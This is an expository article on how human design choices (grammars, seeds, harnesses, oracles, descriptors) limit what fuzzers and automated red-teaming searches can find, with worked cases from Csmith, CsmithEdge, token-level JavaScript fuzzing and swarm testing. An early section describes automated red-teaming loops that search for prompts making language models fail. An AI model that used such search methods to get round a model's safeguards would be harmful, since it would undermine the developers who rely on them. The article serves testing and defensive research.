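# How grammars, seed corpora and diversity descriptors limit what automated failure search can find

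## How an automated failure search works and where human choices enter

Automated failure search is a way of testing software and AI models in which a program generates many inputs, runs the system under test (the target) on each, and keeps those that make the target misbehave. The best-known form is fuzzing, which is done by a program called a fuzzer. In *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (2018), Manès, Han and colleagues trace the word to a 1990 paper by Miller and colleagues, whose "fuzz" program fed streams of random characters to other programs. Adobe, Cisco, Google and Microsoft have since made fuzzing part of their secure software development. AI developers have built searches that work the same way for red teaming, the search for prompts that make a language model behave in unsafe or unwanted ways.

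Automated failure search is appealing because a machine will try inputs that no person would type. Manès and colleagues define fuzzing as running a program on inputs from a space that extends beyond those its programmer expected. The fuzzer's designer has expectations too, and writes them into the rules that produce inputs, the examples the search starts from and the labels used to sort what it finds. Whether the search can find a failure its designer had not imagined depends on how tightly each of these choices restricts it.

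### One turn of the loop

*Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) gives the core algorithm in about a dozen lines. A search starts with a seed corpus, a collection of example inputs. It picks one, alters it, runs the target on the altered version and records what happened. If the record passes a fixed test for whether it is interesting, the altered input joins the queue and may be altered again later. Otherwise, the search drops it. The search repeats these steps until time runs out or it reaches some goal. Some fuzzers instead write each input from scratch according to a grammar, a set of rewriting rules that defines which strings are well formed. The simplest fuzzers keep no memory of earlier rounds. In every fuzzer, the part that produces inputs is called the generator.

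The harness is the small program that passes each input to the code under test, so it determines which functions and options run. The oracle is the check that determines whether an input caused a failure, such as a crash or a disagreement between two programs that should agree. People then read the failures it flags. Coverage feedback shows which code an input executed. Many fuzzers keep an input for further alteration only if it reached code that no earlier input had reached, so the search can build on new inputs whether or not anything has failed.

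The same loop runs when the target is a language model. *CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes a red-teaming framework from Microsoft Research that repeats seven steps in each round. The program reads its record of earlier rounds, chooses a category of risk and a strategy for testing it, and looks for a related case in a bank of seeds. A model called the Challenger then writes a test prompt, and the target answers. Another model, the Judge, decides whether the answer is a failure and how serious it is. The program scores and saves the result, which affects the category it chooses in later rounds.

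After a first pass over all the categories, the program mostly chooses where to test next by drawing a random number for each category and picking the category with the highest draw. For a category that has produced *f* failures in *n* tests, the number comes from the distribution Beta(*f* + 1, *n* − *f* + 1). The program therefore tends to pick categories that have yielded failures, but it still picks a category with few tests now and then, because the possible draws for that category are widely spread.

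Amazon (2025) describes a simpler version in the technical report on its Nova models. Human evaluators supply prompts that might draw a prohibited response, a dedicated model writes more from these examples, and the prompts that succeed are used in the next round.

### What people settle before it starts

Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Human in the Loop for Fuzz Testing*, observe that most current fuzzing frameworks use human experts only to set up the run and to sort through the suspected bugs afterwards. The search itself runs without human intervention, but the human choices made during set-up already determine much of what can happen in it.

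If the generator works from a grammar, someone wrote the grammar and set the weights that determine how often it uses each rule. *Tuning Random Generators* (2025) explains that testers find it very hard to work out which individual weights will give the overall distribution they want. If the generator alters existing inputs, someone chose its mutation operators, the rules for turning an old input into a new one. AFL, a popular fuzzer, has an operator that reads four bytes of a file as an integer and adds or subtracts a small random number, which AFL's developers chose to keep below 35 by default.

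People also choose the seeds. In an example from Manès and colleagues, anyone fuzzing an MP3 player has an unlimited supply of valid MP3 files and must choose some to start from. Testers also write most harnesses by hand. To fuzz a library, they write a program that calls its functions, and any code those calls never reach goes untested. The usual oracle in fuzzing reports any run that ends in a fatal signal from the operating system. This check takes little effort and applies very widely, but it misses a program that finishes normally with a wrong answer. A harmful reply from a language model doesn't trigger such a signal, so someone has to write a rubric for a judge.

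Some searches, called quality-diversity searches, look for a collection of solutions that are each strong and differ from one another. They store each solution in an archive, a grid of cells, according to its descriptors. Descriptors are features, such as length or topic, that a designer chose in advance or the system learned. In MAP-Elites, the standard quality-diversity algorithm, each cell holds only the best solution found for it so far.

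In CART's default set-up, the designers make many of the choices before the first prompt is sent. Zhang and colleagues specify 12 risk categories, 9 categories of model capability, 12 testing strategies, 4,090 seed cases across three families of tests, a budget of 1,000 or 3,200 rounds, and a rubric for the Judge. Combining the risks and capabilities gives a table of 108 cells, and each probe is assigned to one main cell. Users can substitute other categories for another deployment, but the categories are fixed within each run. The risk category is also assigned in the second step of each round, before the target has answered. If a probe meant to test for excessive refusal exposes a more unusual problem, it therefore still counts towards excessive refusal unless a secondary tag is added to record the difference.

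Such decisions remain when a language model writes the inputs. *FunFuzz* (2026) uses a model to write inputs for a fuzzer, and each round still draws from a predefined set of generation strategies.

### What a generator can produce, and how often

Yu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Complexity Theory of Randomised Testing*, model a generator as a machine that reads a stream of coin flips and eventually prints an input. If some sequence of *k* flips makes it print a particular string, that string has a probability of at least 1/2^*k* on every attempt. If no finite sequence does, the probability is zero. The reachable set is all inputs with a probability above zero, and the input distribution is how probability is divided among them.

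*Bounding Random Test Set Size with Computational Learning Theory* (2024) defines random testing in terms of a set of possible inputs, a distribution over it, and a number of draws *n*. If a failure requires a kind of input that turns up with probability *p*, and the draws are independent, the chance that all *n* draws miss that kind of input is (1 − *p*)^*n*, and the average wait for one is 1/*p* draws. If *p* is zero, the search never produces such an input, however large *n* grows. If *p* is small but positive, the search will almost certainly produce one given enough draws, but it may take a very long time.

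Ng, Mittelman and colleagues (2026), in *Underpinning Property-Based Testing*, describe a generator of whole numbers that starts at zero and flips a fair coin at each step to decide whether to stop or add one. It can produce any whole number, and the probability of producing *n* is 1/2^(*n*+1). But numbers above 30 have a combined probability of 1/2^31, about one in two billion, so in practice testing will miss a bug that appears only with those numbers. Ng and colleagues point out that existing tools can prove that a generator produces all valid inputs and only valid ones, but such a proof does not show how likely each input is.

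A skew in what a generator produces is not always visible in its rules. In *High-Performance Generation of Constrained Inputs*, Crump, Turcotte and colleagues (2025) asked a generator for tables in which every row had the same number of fields. Tables of any size would have met this condition, but the generator produced only tables with a single row or a single column.

When a search builds on its earlier finds, the distribution of inputs it generates changes as the queue fills. An input that no single alteration of a seed can produce may be reachable after twenty alterations, if the search keeps the nineteen inputs in between.

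### A calculator with two faults

A toy target makes the different ways of missing a failure easier to see. A calculator program accepts typed arithmetic and has two faults: it crashes on any division by zero, and it crashes when brackets nest 40 deep or more. A tester writes this grammar for it:

```
expression → operand
           | operand + number
           | operand − number
           | operand × number
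operand    → number | ( expression )
number     → digit | digit number
digit      → 0 | 1 | 2 | … | 9
```

To produce an input, the generator starts from "expression" and keeps replacing each name with one of its alternatives, chosen at random, until only characters remain. The grammar is a simplified variant of the arithmetic grammar in *Building Fast Fuzzers* (Gopinath and Zeller, 2019). The tester left out the division rule, perhaps because the only manual available described an earlier model.

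The search therefore cannot find the division fault, because no sequence of choices writes a division sign. The input 1/0 has probability zero however long the search runs. Gopinath and Zeller warn of the "blind spots" that come with an incomplete or obsolete grammar, and *Token-Level Fuzzing* (2023) makes the general point that a grammar-based fuzzer can find only the bugs its grammar can express. The gap doesn't show in the results either, because the run would also report no division failures if the calculator divided correctly.

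The bracket fault is reachable, but only just. Each operand is either a number or a bracketed expression, and each expression contains exactly one operand, so with even odds the chance of nesting at least *d* deep is 1/2^*d*. For 40 levels that comes to about one in 1.1 trillion. At a thousand inputs a second, the average wait is some 35 years. If the tester changes the odds so that the generator opens a bracket nine times in ten, the chance rises to 0.9^40, or about one in 68, and the fault turns up in under a tenth of a second. The reachable set is the same in both cases. (A designer who worries about endless recursion may also cap the depth, as Gopinath and Zeller do to keep their generator from running out of stack memory. A cap of 20 levels of brackets would put the fault out of reach altogether.)

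If the tester adds the division rule and adopts the better odds, both crashes occur within seconds, but the fuzzer may still discard one of them. Fuzzers discard duplicate crashes, which they often identify by comparing the chain of functions that the program was in when it stopped. Manès and colleagues report that some implementations compare only one function, while others compare three or five. If both crashes happen inside the calculator's "evaluate" function and the fuzzer compares only that function, it treats them as one bug, keeps the first and discards the other. An archive with a single cell for crashes in "evaluate" would also lose one of them.

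A narrow oracle can also cause a search to miss failures. If the calculator returned an arbitrary number for a division by zero instead of crashing, an oracle that checks only for crashes would miss the error. Testers can catch this case with a sanitizer, a tool that adds checks to a program during compilation.

A search can also discard a useful input before anything has failed. Suppose the tester drops the grammar, starts from the seed "7", and uses a single mutation operator that wraps one pair of brackets around an existing input, once per round. Forty applications would reach the fault. But an expression with two levels of brackets runs the same code as an expression with one, so a search that keeps only inputs reaching new code discards the two-level expression and never builds a third level. AFL reduces the problem by also recording, in coarse ranges, how many times each branch of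 the code ran.

These misses need different remedies. Finding the division fault required a new rule. Finding the bracket fault required either different odds or 35 years of running time. Keeping the discarded crash required a finer comparison, and more running time would not have helped because the fuzzer would have merged the same two crashes every time. A tester who sees only the list of reported crashes cannot tell which remedy to apply.

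### What "unanticipated" can mean

Claims that a search found something unanticipated run together several things that the calculator keeps apart.

If the grammar includes division, the generator may well produce ((8 − 3) × 41) / 0, which will crash the calculator. Quite possibly nobody had ever typed that string before, but calculators can mishandle division by zero, a well-known problem that the tester would have put on any list of likely faults. The crash is a new instance of a known failure class, meaning a group of failures with a common cause. A working search finds many such instances.

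The input with forty nested brackets is more surprising. The tester included brackets in the grammar because arithmetic uses them, but never considered nesting forty of them. Programs were already known to run out of memory under deep recursion, but nobody had thought to try this input. A search can find such an input if the grammar can generate it and the probability of doing so is not extremely low.

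Suppose the calculator sometimes carries part of one result over into the next, so that a certain expression gives a wrong answer when typed after a certain other one. The tester has never heard of this class of failure, and no category or rubric names it. A harness that starts a fresh calculator for every input hides the fault, because it arises only when one input follows another. A harness that leaves the calculator running could expose it, but only if the oracle can detect wrong answers, for instance by comparing them with those of a second calculator. Someone must then look at the mismatch and recognise that it is not a rounding error.

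A search can find new instances of a known failure class that its designers had not imagined. Whether it can find untried inputs depends on the generator and on what the search keeps as it runs. Whether it can find unnamed classes of failure depends at least as much on the breadth of the oracle. A crash oracle reports a crash even if nobody had thought of its cause, while a judge model working from a list of harms may well miss one that is not on the list.

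## What a grammar-based generator cannot write

The calculator's grammar lacked a division rule because the tester overlooked it. Designers of grammars for real programs also forget some inputs, and they exclude others on purpose because those would fail the target's first checks or make the results meaningless.

### From a grammar to an input

Gopinath and Zeller work with a fuller arithmetic grammar than the calculator's, with division, decimals and signs:

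```
expression → term | term + expression | term − expression
term       → factor | factor × term | factor / term
factor     → integer | integer . integer | + factor | − factor | ( expression )
integer    → digit | digit integer
digit      → 0 | 1 | 2 | … | 9
```

Replacing the leftmost name each time, the generator reaches the input 5 × 3.8 in eleven steps:

```
expression
term
factor × term
integer × term
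digit × term
5 × term
5 × factor
5 × integer . integer
5 × digit . integer
5 × 3 . integer
5 × 3 . digit
5 × 3 . 8
```

If the generator chooses among the alternatives with equal odds, it has a one in 5.4 million chance of making these eleven choices. No other sequence of choices produces the same string, so this is also the chance of generating the string on any given attempt.

The grammar cannot produce .8 or 1e9, which many calculators accept. It also cannot produce 3..8 or an expression that ends with a multiplication sign, which a calculator ought to reject. Both gaps matter because a program has to process whatever its users type, and the code that rejects invalid input can be as faulty as the code that evaluates valid input.

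A generator can miss bugs even when its grammar is copied from an official specification. In *Fuzzing with Fast Failure Feedback*, Gopinath, Bendrissou and colleagues (2020) point out that a specification may not describe the implementation correctly, "which is precisely where bugs hide". They note that few parsers follow the standard correctly even for JSON, a simple format for exchanging data. If a JSON parser wrongly accepts some string, a generator that follows the standard will never write that string.

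The same paper gives a short calculation in favour of using a grammar anyway. The four characters [{}] are valid JSON. A generator that picks four bytes at random writes them once in 256^4 attempts, or about four billion. Nearly all its other outputs fail in the parser, the part of the program that checks an input's structure, and never reach the code behind it. A grammar gets every input past the parser. Gopinath and Zeller credit one grammar-based fuzzer, LangFuzz, with finding more than 2,600 vulnerabilities in the JavaScript interpreters of Firefox and Chrome.

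### Constructs that nobody described

In 2012 the developers of Frama-C, a set of tools for analysing C programs, were testing it with Csmith, a generator of random C programs. These tests exposed many bugs, but over the same period the developers found and fixed others while using Frama-C on case studies. Some of those concerned the "switch" statement, which chooses among several branches according to a value. Cuoq (2012), in *Csmith testing*, judged that Csmith would have found these very quickly if it had generated "switch" statements, which it did not do at the time. Csmith also did not generate the formal annotations that Frama-C reads alongside C code, so the tests barely exercised the code that handles them.

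Cuoq's remark about "switch" is a developer's judgement rather than an experimental result, but the circumstances support it. The generator was good at finding such bugs in the constructs it covered, and people found the remaining ones through ordinary use.

The same gap arises in tests of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Google's kernel fuzzer, syzkaller, tests it with short programs made up of system calls, the requests by which programs open files, send data or control devices. For each call, people write a description that gives the type of every argument, the values it may take, and any result that later calls use, such as the handle of an open file. Together the descriptions work as a grammar for sequences of system calls.

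Drivers, the parts of the kernel that control devices, are hard for a fuzzer to test without a description. Many drivers offer dozens of operations through a single system call, ioctl, which takes a command number and a block of data whose layout depends on that number. Without a description, the fuzzer has to open the right device, find a valid 32-bit number and arrange the data correctly. A blind guess has a one in 4.3 billion chance of matching a particular number. Feedback from the kernel can improve on blind guessing, so an undescribed driver is not strictly out of reach, but it gets very little testing compared with a described one. Writing descriptions takes skilled labour, so projects such as KernelGPT use language models to do it.

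### Why Csmith's programs need a single meaning

A compiler translates source code into a program that a machine can run. A compiler crash is obvious, but a miscompilation, where the compiler silently produces a program that computes the wrong answer, is hard to detect without knowing the right answer. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, avoid this difficulty by comparing compilers. Their generator, Csmith, writes a C program that ends by printing a checksum of its variables. A test harness compiles the program with several compilers and runs each result, and any difference between the checksums points to a bug. With three or more compilers, a majority vote suggests which one is at fault.

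One bug found this way was in a version of GCC, a widely used open-source compiler, that came with Ubuntu Linux. The compiler translated a function that checks whether 1 is greater than 255 into one that returns true. Over three years Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested both crashed and miscompiled valid programs.

The comparison works only if each program has exactly one correct result, and many C programs do not. *CSMITHEDGE* (Even-Mendoza, Cadar and Donaldson) gives the example of a function that squares a 32-bit integer and prints a message if the result is negative. With an input of one million, the product is too large for 32 bits and wraps round to a negative number. When GCC 7.5 or LLVM 11, another major open-source compiler, compiles the program without optimisation, it prints the message. At higher optimisation levels it does not. Neither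 result is a compiler bug, because the C standard does not define what happens when a signed integer overflows. A compiler may therefore assume that overflow never happens, in which case a square is never negative and the test can be deleted.

The 1999 C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, where the compiler may choose among several options, such as the order in which it evaluates a function's arguments. If a generated program depended on any of these, a difference between two compilers' results would not show that either had a bug. Yang and colleagues therefore made it Csmith's main design goal that every generated program have a single meaning, and tried to include as much of the C language as that goal allowed.

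Csmith builds a program from the top down. At each point it picks a construct from its grammar according to a table of probabilities, and a filter rejects choices that are invalid there, such as a "continue" statement outside a loop. Csmith then fills in variables and types and runs safety checks on the new fragment. If the fragment fails, Csmith deletes it and generates another. For example, when Csmith is adding a variable p to the result of a function call, the checks may show that the function can change p. The sum would then depend on which operand the compiler evaluates first, so Csmith replaces the call with something else.

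Loops need an additional check, because a statement near the top of a loop may be safe on the first pass but unsafe on the second if a later statement has changed a pointer (a variable that holds a memory address). When Csmith closes a loop, it analyses the whole program again and deletes code from the end of the loop until everything is safe.

Csmith handles arithmetic differently because it does not work out in advance the values that determine whether an operation overflows. Instead of a plain division *a*/*b*, it writes an expression that returns *a* if *b* is zero and otherwise performs the division. It wraps every operation that could go wrong in a similar check.

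### The programs Csmith rules out

Yang and colleagues had not yet added some features to the 2011 version of Csmith, including strings, floating-point numbers, recursion and dynamic memory allocation. They excluded others because they wanted to test the middle of the compiler, where most optimisation takes place. Every program Csmith generates therefore passes the parser and the type checker. They left out redundant brackets and some forms of loop, since compilers reduce these to the same internal form early on. They acknowledge that this makes Csmith poor at finding departures from the C standard.

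Csmith's safety rules also exclude potentially unsafe arithmetic without a wrapper, variables without a starting value, and jumps that skip a variable's initialization. A program that broke these rules could have undefined behavior, which would make it worthless for comparing compilers.

But the rules also exclude many valid programs. Undefined behaviour makes a program invalid only if the offending line runs. A division by zero in a branch that never runs is harmless, and a correct compiler must keep it harmless. Csmith cannot determine whether a branch will run while generating it, so it applies the same rules everywhere. Even-Mendoza and colleagues cite earlier work which found that an average of 29% of the lines in a Csmith program never run. The safety rules are unnecessary in those lines, and they exclude code that could reveal when a compiler wrongly moves or evaluates it.

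Yang and colleagues let Csmith write programs that may never finish, because the oracle can handle them with a time limit. About one in ten Csmith programs seems never to finish. Requiring every program to finish would have forced loops into a narrow form. It would also have hidden a kind of bug they had found, in which the compiler wrongly ends a program meant to run forever.

### When compilers become immune

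Groce and Regehr describe a pattern they have seen many times. A fuzzer finds many bugs in a program, developers fix them, and the fuzzer eventually finds almost no new ones. Then a different fuzzer finds many bugs in the same program. They call the program immune to the earlier fuzzer. Even-Mendoza and colleagues quote a July 2019 tweet by Regehr, one of Csmith's developers, who had just run a million Csmith tests on LLVM overnight without a crash or miscompilation.

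The bugs that remain in an immune compiler may be triggered only by programs that the generator cannot produce, or produces too rarely to expose them. *Addressing the Saturation Effect in Compiler Testing* attributes this immunity to the restrictive form of the generated programs and the lack of feedback from the compiler under test. Even-Mendoza, Sharma and colleagues address immunity with a fuzzer that alters existing C programs and uses coverage feedback.

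Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr (2020) wrote a new generator, YARPGen. Like Csmith, it avoids undefined behaviour, but it tracks the types and possible values of variables, so it does not have to wrap every operation in a check. It also has policies that steer its programs towards code that compilers can optimise. *Random Testing for C and C++ Compilers with YARPGen* reports that these policies raised the number of times compilers applied the optimisations under study by an average of 20% for LLVM and 40% for GCC. According to Even-Mendoza and colleagues, YARPGen found many bugs in mainstream compilers that Csmith could not find. The nights when Csmith found no bugs were therefore little evidence of how many remained.

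LLVM has reportedly since become immune to YARPGen as well. Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr then rebuilt YARPGen to concentrate on loops, and the new version found 122 bugs (*Fuzzing Loop Optimizations in Compilers for C++ and Data-Parallel Languages*). These included bugs in compilers for data-parallel languages as well as in GCC and LLVM, so the total does not measure how many bugs the new version could find in compilers that had withstood the old one.

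### Relaxing the rules and checking afterwards

Writing a new generator is a large job. Even-Mendoza and colleagues instead tried to get past the immunity by making Csmith less strict. Their tool, CsmithEdge, relaxes seven of Csmith's restrictions at random and then checks whether the resulting program is still valid.

| Restriction relaxed | What a program may now contain | Highest probability in tests for miscompilation |
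|---|---|---|
| Null pointers | Use of a pointer that may lead nowhere | 1 |
| Dangling pointers | Use of a pointer to memory that is no longer in use | 1 |
| Jumps | A "goto" that skips over the line giving a variable its value | 1 |
| Addresses of parameters | A function passing on the address of one of its own parameters | 0.5 |
| Starting values | Variables declared without a value | 0.35 |
| Array bounds | An array index that may fall outside the array | 0.25 |
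| Conflicting access | A variable read and changed with no fixed order between the two | 0 |

For each new program, CsmithEdge has a 50% chance of switching on each permitted relaxation. For each one it switches on, it draws a probability between zero and the limit in the table, then applies the relaxation with that probability at each opportunity. Varying the settings from test to test like this is called swarm testing. Even-Mendoza and colleagues set the limits by trial and error, to get less conservative programs without too many that have undefined behaviour.

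Four existing tools then look for undefined behaviour. Three are sanitizers, which slow a program down by a factor of two or three. The fourth, Frama-C, is more thorough but slows it down by a factor of about 28, so it runs last. None of them can detect conflicting access, so CsmithEdge never allows it when looking for miscompilations.

CsmithEdge can still use rejected programs with undefined behavior to look for compiler crashes and hangs, because a compiler should not crash or hang on any program, valid or not. In runs that look only for crashes and hangs, it permits all seven relaxations and lets each probability go up to 1. How strict the generator has to be therefore depends on the oracle, because of these two kinds of check, only comparing outputs needs valid programs.

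CsmithEdge then removes the arithmetic wrappers that a program doesn't need. It attaches a warning to each wrapper, runs the program once, and removes every wrapper whose warning never appears. One run is enough because a Csmith program takes no input and so runs the same way every time. The program's arithmetic is still safe, but much of it is now in the plain form that Csmith never generates.

Checking every program for undefined behaviour took too long, so CsmithEdge compiles and runs each program first and checks it only if the compilers disagree. Some programs with undefined behaviour go unchecked because the compilers agree on them, but these do no harm since they produce no bug report. Even-Mendoza and colleagues examined many apparent miscompilations by hand and found only one that was due to undefined behaviour.

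Over six months, researchers regularly ran both Csmith and CsmithEdge on then-recent versions of GCC and LLVM. They also tested Microsoft's C compiler for 24 hours on programs the two tools had already generated. CsmithEdge exposed seven previously unknown miscompilation bugs: five in GCC, one in LLVM and one in Microsoft's compiler. It also exposed two bugs that made GCC hang, which GCC's developers had already fixed independently. Csmith found no bugs in any of the three compilers.

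The campaign was open-ended, so the totals do not show how many bugs each tool finds per hour. They are convincing mainly because Even-Mendoza and colleagues identified which relaxation each bug needed. The Microsoft bug needed an access far outside an array, in code that a test should have kept from running. The compiler moved the access ahead of the test, and the program crashed. Csmith does not generate accesses that might go out of bounds, so it could not have found this bug.

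The other six miscompilations appeared only after CsmithEdge removed the redundant arithmetic wrappers. In one, C required the program to skip the second half of an "or" because the first half was true, but GCC's translation carried out an assignment there anyway. All six also required the remaining wrappers to be macros, which paste the check directly into the surrounding code. Csmith can write its wrappers this way, but by default it writes them as separate functions. The most productive change was therefore to the wrappers, which Csmith's developers had added purely to keep the oracle reliable.

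Even-Mendoza and colleagues generated 135,000 programs each with Csmith and CsmithEdge and recorded which lines of the compilers ran. CsmithEdge reached about 4,400 more lines of GCC than Csmith, and about 500 more lines of LLVM. Many of the additional lines in GCC simplify arithmetic, for example by replacing a test of whether *x* × *C* equals *y* × *C* with a test of whether *x* equals *y*. This pattern does not arise when a wrapper surrounds each multiplication, so programs with those wrappers would not expose a bug in the rule that handles it. Each tool also reached some lines that the other missed.

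CsmithEdge was moderately slower than Csmith. With the default time limit of 50 seconds per program, it produced about 215 usable programs an hour, compared with Csmith's 346. If CsmithEdge had checked every program for undefined behaviour, it would have produced only 105 an hour. In tests only for crashes, which don't need this check, the two tools generated programs at almost the same rate.

CsmithEdge's limits also come from its designers. In choosing which rules to relax, Even-Mendoza and colleagues were guided by which ones Csmith already had a switch for and which ones they could change without breaking the rest of its code. Rules that were hard to change remain in force, even though they may hide bugs. CsmithEdge still generates only C, so it doesn't test the parts of GCC and LLVM that handle C++.

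### Bugs that need invalid code

CsmithEdge's programs may have undefined behavior, but they are still meant to compile. Some bugs appear only when the input breaks the rules of the language. *Token-Level Fuzzing* describes two earlier examples in browsers' JavaScript engines, which run the code in web pages. Triggering the first, in Google Chrome's V8 engine, required a function that declared a constant with the same name as one of its parameters, which JavaScript forbids. The resulting error led V8 to miscalculate the size of an object, and code could then write outside the object's memory. Triggering the second, in Microsoft's Edge, required an equals sign inside an object definition where the language calls for a colon. Edge's parser misread the mistake, and the engine later treated one type of data as another.

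*Token-Level Fuzzing* presents both bugs as ones that a fuzzer following a strict grammar cannot find. This is clearly true of the Edge bug, since no rule of a correct grammar puts an equals sign there, but less clear for the V8 bug. A simple grammar like the arithmetic one above expands each name without regard to what surrounds it, so a JavaScript grammar of this type could reuse a parameter's name by accident. A generator that tracks names so that its programs run without errors would produce a larger share of valid inputs, but it could not reuse the name and so would miss the bug.

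A generator can also lose patterns that nobody meant to exclude. Fuzzilli, a fuzzer for JavaScript engines, alters programs in its own intermediate language and translates them into JavaScript before each test. This language assigns each variable a value exactly once, a convention called static single assignment, which makes it easier to follow how data moves through a program and to alter it sensibly. *Token-Level Fuzzing* reports that Fuzzilli's output therefore never reassigned a variable or nested one expression inside another, and that Fuzzilli also could not produce many kinds of syntax error. This account comes from the developers of a competing tool and describes Fuzzilli as it was in 2019.

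A representation without nesting has to split the expression (*a* + *b*) × *c* into two lines, one that stores the sum and one that multiplies the stored value by *c*. The result is the same, and the difference may hardly matter to an optimiser that breaks expressions into small steps anyway. But the two versions are different inputs to a parser, and this representation cannot produce the nested one. Csmith's developers knowingly made a similar trade-off when they left out redundant brackets.

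Token-level fuzzing follows no grammar, but it avoids the waste of altering single characters. AFL, which flips bits and bytes, might turn "while" into "whkle", which the parser would reject. Token-Level AFL, a modified version, splits each seed into tokens (whole words, numbers and symbols) and gives each distinct token a number. It alters the lists of numbers and translates them back into JavaScript before each test. It may replace "while" with "if", or with a word that makes no sense in that position. It can also insert or overwrite up to three tokens at a time, or copy a whole statement from one input into another.

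The method's developers limited it to fifteen variable names and to numbers that are powers of two or their immediate neighbours. The other tokens come from the seeds, so a keyword that appears in no seed cannot appear in any input unless someone adds it by hand.

V8 could parse 10.7% of AFL's inputs and 30% of Token-Level AFL's. A 70% failure rate would be a serious problem for Csmith, but it matters less here because the parser is also under test. The oracle detects crashes, memory corruption and failed internal checks, which are meaningful whether or not the input is valid JavaScript.

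Over 60 days, Token-Level AFL found 29 previously unknown bugs in four engines: 16 in V8, six in Microsoft's ChakraCore, four in JavaScriptCore and three in SpiderMonkey. Many were in the parsers. One V8 bug required a stray number directly after a call to a parent class's constructor. Recently added parser code accepted this invalid code and then miscalculated a position in an array, which corrupted memory. Other bugs needed no invalid code, including one that appeared only after a long series of valid operations on an array.

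The developers also compared Token-Level AFL with four other fuzzers: AFL, Fuzzilli, CodeAlchemist and Superion. They ran each fuzzer on each engine for three days on 30 processor cores, and repeated every run five times. Fuzzilli had no code for running on ChakraCore, so they tested it on only the other three engines. Together, the five fuzzers found 27 distinct bugs. Token-Level AFL found 19, including 15 that none of the others found. CodeAlchemist came second with eight.

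*Token-Level Fuzzing* acknowledges that the comparison favours its new method. The rival fuzzers were publicly available, so other people had probably already run them on the same engines, and developers would have fixed the bugs those runs found. Compilers had become immune to Csmith in the same way. The result is good evidence that the new method reaches different bugs, but weaker evidence that it is better overall.

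Token-Level AFL also missed eight bugs that other fuzzers found. Two of them, both in JavaScriptCore, were found only by Fuzzilli, despite the limits of its intermediate language. Token-Level AFL's developers saw no obvious feature common to all eight. Each bug required particular valid operations in a particular order, and the developers thought Token-Level AFL could have generated those sequences with different seeds or better luck.

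## Inputs that are possible but almost never generated

The search could have found the calculator's bracket fault, but it would have needed decades if it chose each option with equal probability. A tester using a grammar can often calculate the probability of generating such an input, and can change that probability without adding or removing a rule.

### Probabilities attached to rules

A probabilistic grammar gives each alternative in a rule a probability, and the probabilities for any one name add up to 1. A derivation is a complete sequence of choices, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of those choices. If several derivations produce the same string, the string's probability is the sum of theirs. If the inputs that trigger a failure have a combined probability of *p*, it takes an average of 1/*p* tries to generate one of them.

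Kirschner and Soremekun (2025), in *Directed Grammar-Based Test Generation*, give the example of a small function, "euclid", that finds the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers. It crashes if the second number is 0 and the first is not. This grammar describes its inputs, with probabilities learned from examples in which most numbers have several digits:

```
start   → euclid( integer , integer )
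integer → digit [0.04] | nonzero number [0.96]
number  → digit [0.74] | digit number [0.26]
digit   → 0 [0.09] | nonzero [0.91]
nonzero → 1 | 2 | … | 9
```

The generator can produce the number 0 only by choosing "digit" and then "0", which has a probability of 0.04 × 0.09, or 0.0036. The first number is almost always nonzero, so about one input in 279 crashes the function. If the generator instead chooses among alternatives with equal probability, a number is 0 with probability 1/2 × 1/2, and the chance of a crash rises to 1/4 × 3/4, or nearly one in five.

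Choosing each alternative with equal probability can make some inputs more likely than others. In this grammar, 0 is as likely as the other nine digits together because it has its own alternative. If the grammar listed all ten digits under "digit", it would describe the same strings, but only about one input in 21 would cause the crash.

Depth limits skew the output further. Kirschner and Soremekun tried a generator that chose among alternatives with equal odds until the derivation was three levels deep, then always took the alternative that finished soonest. For "digit" that alternative is 0, since any other digit takes one more step. The four sample inputs they print from this generator contain eight numbers, including 300, 3100 and 8500, and all end in 0. They attribute the many zeros to the equal odds. Equal odds alone would produce eight final zeros only once in 256 attempts, so the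 depth limit is probably responsible too. If the limit always takes effect before the last digit, this generator cannot produce 307.

### Leaving features out

Until 2012, people who built random testers generally tried to let every test use as many features as possible. A feature is anything the generator can switch on or off, such as a kind of call or a programming language construct. In *Swarm Testing*, Groce, Zhang and colleagues (2012) instead proposed enabling only a random subset of the features for each test. CsmithEdge later varied its relaxations in the same way.

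A stack is a store of items in which "push" adds an item and "pop" removes the newest one. Suppose a faulty stack crashes after 20 pushes in a row, and each test consists of 20 calls. If each call is equally likely to be a push or a pop, the chance that a test triggers the crash is 1/2^20, or one in 1,048,576.

Suppose the tester tosses a coin for each of the two features before every test to decide whether to keep it. A quarter of the tests keep both, a quarter keep only pop, a quarter keep neither and are empty, and a quarter keep only push. Every push-only test triggers the crash, so the average number of tests needed to find it falls from about a million to four.

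In a similar example from Groce and colleagues, tests vary in length and the stack crashes when it has to hold more than 32 items. Ordinary random testing triggers the bug about once in 370,000 tests, and swarm testing about once in 16. Each swarm test allows pushes, pops or both, so a third contain only pushes, but many of these are too short to overfill the stack.

Pop suppresses the bug because it removes items that push added. A feature can also make the bug less likely to appear just by taking up room in the test. If the stack has a "top" call, which reads the newest item and changes nothing, each call to top in a test of fixed length leaves room for one fewer push.

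Both effects appear in Groce and colleagues' example of a file system that crashes after 64 calls to "open" with no call to "close". If each test made 512 calls drawn from nine kinds, far fewer than one test in 100,000 would trigger the crash. If the tests left out "close" and at least one other kind of call, more than 80% would trigger it.

The benefit of swarm testing depends on test length, because a short test may well omit a feature by chance. Groce and colleagues tried swarm testing on a data structure with seven operations, using tests of ten calls. About a fifth of the ordinary tests already lacked any given operation, so there was little to gain, and one unlucky set of feature selections did worse than the default on most measures. They also tested a file system with 23 kinds of call, using 200 calls per test. If all 23 kinds are equally likely, only about one ordinary test in 7,300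 lacks a given kind.

### A week on 17 C compilers

The main experiment in *Swarm Testing* used Csmith, a C program generator that its developers had already tuned for several years. Two machines each spent a week trying to crash 17 versions of five C compilers. One ran Csmith with its default settings, which allow every feature in every program. The other used 1,000 random configurations, which each included any given feature with probability one half. The 19 features included pointers, arrays, "goto" statements and integer division.

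| | Default Csmith | Swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 47,477 | 66,699 |
| Programs that crashed at least one compiler | 22,691 | 15,851 |
| Distinct crashes | 73 | 104 |
| Distinct crashes that the other run missed | 16 | 47 |
| Distinct crashes, counting only the buggiest version of each compiler | 37 | 56 |

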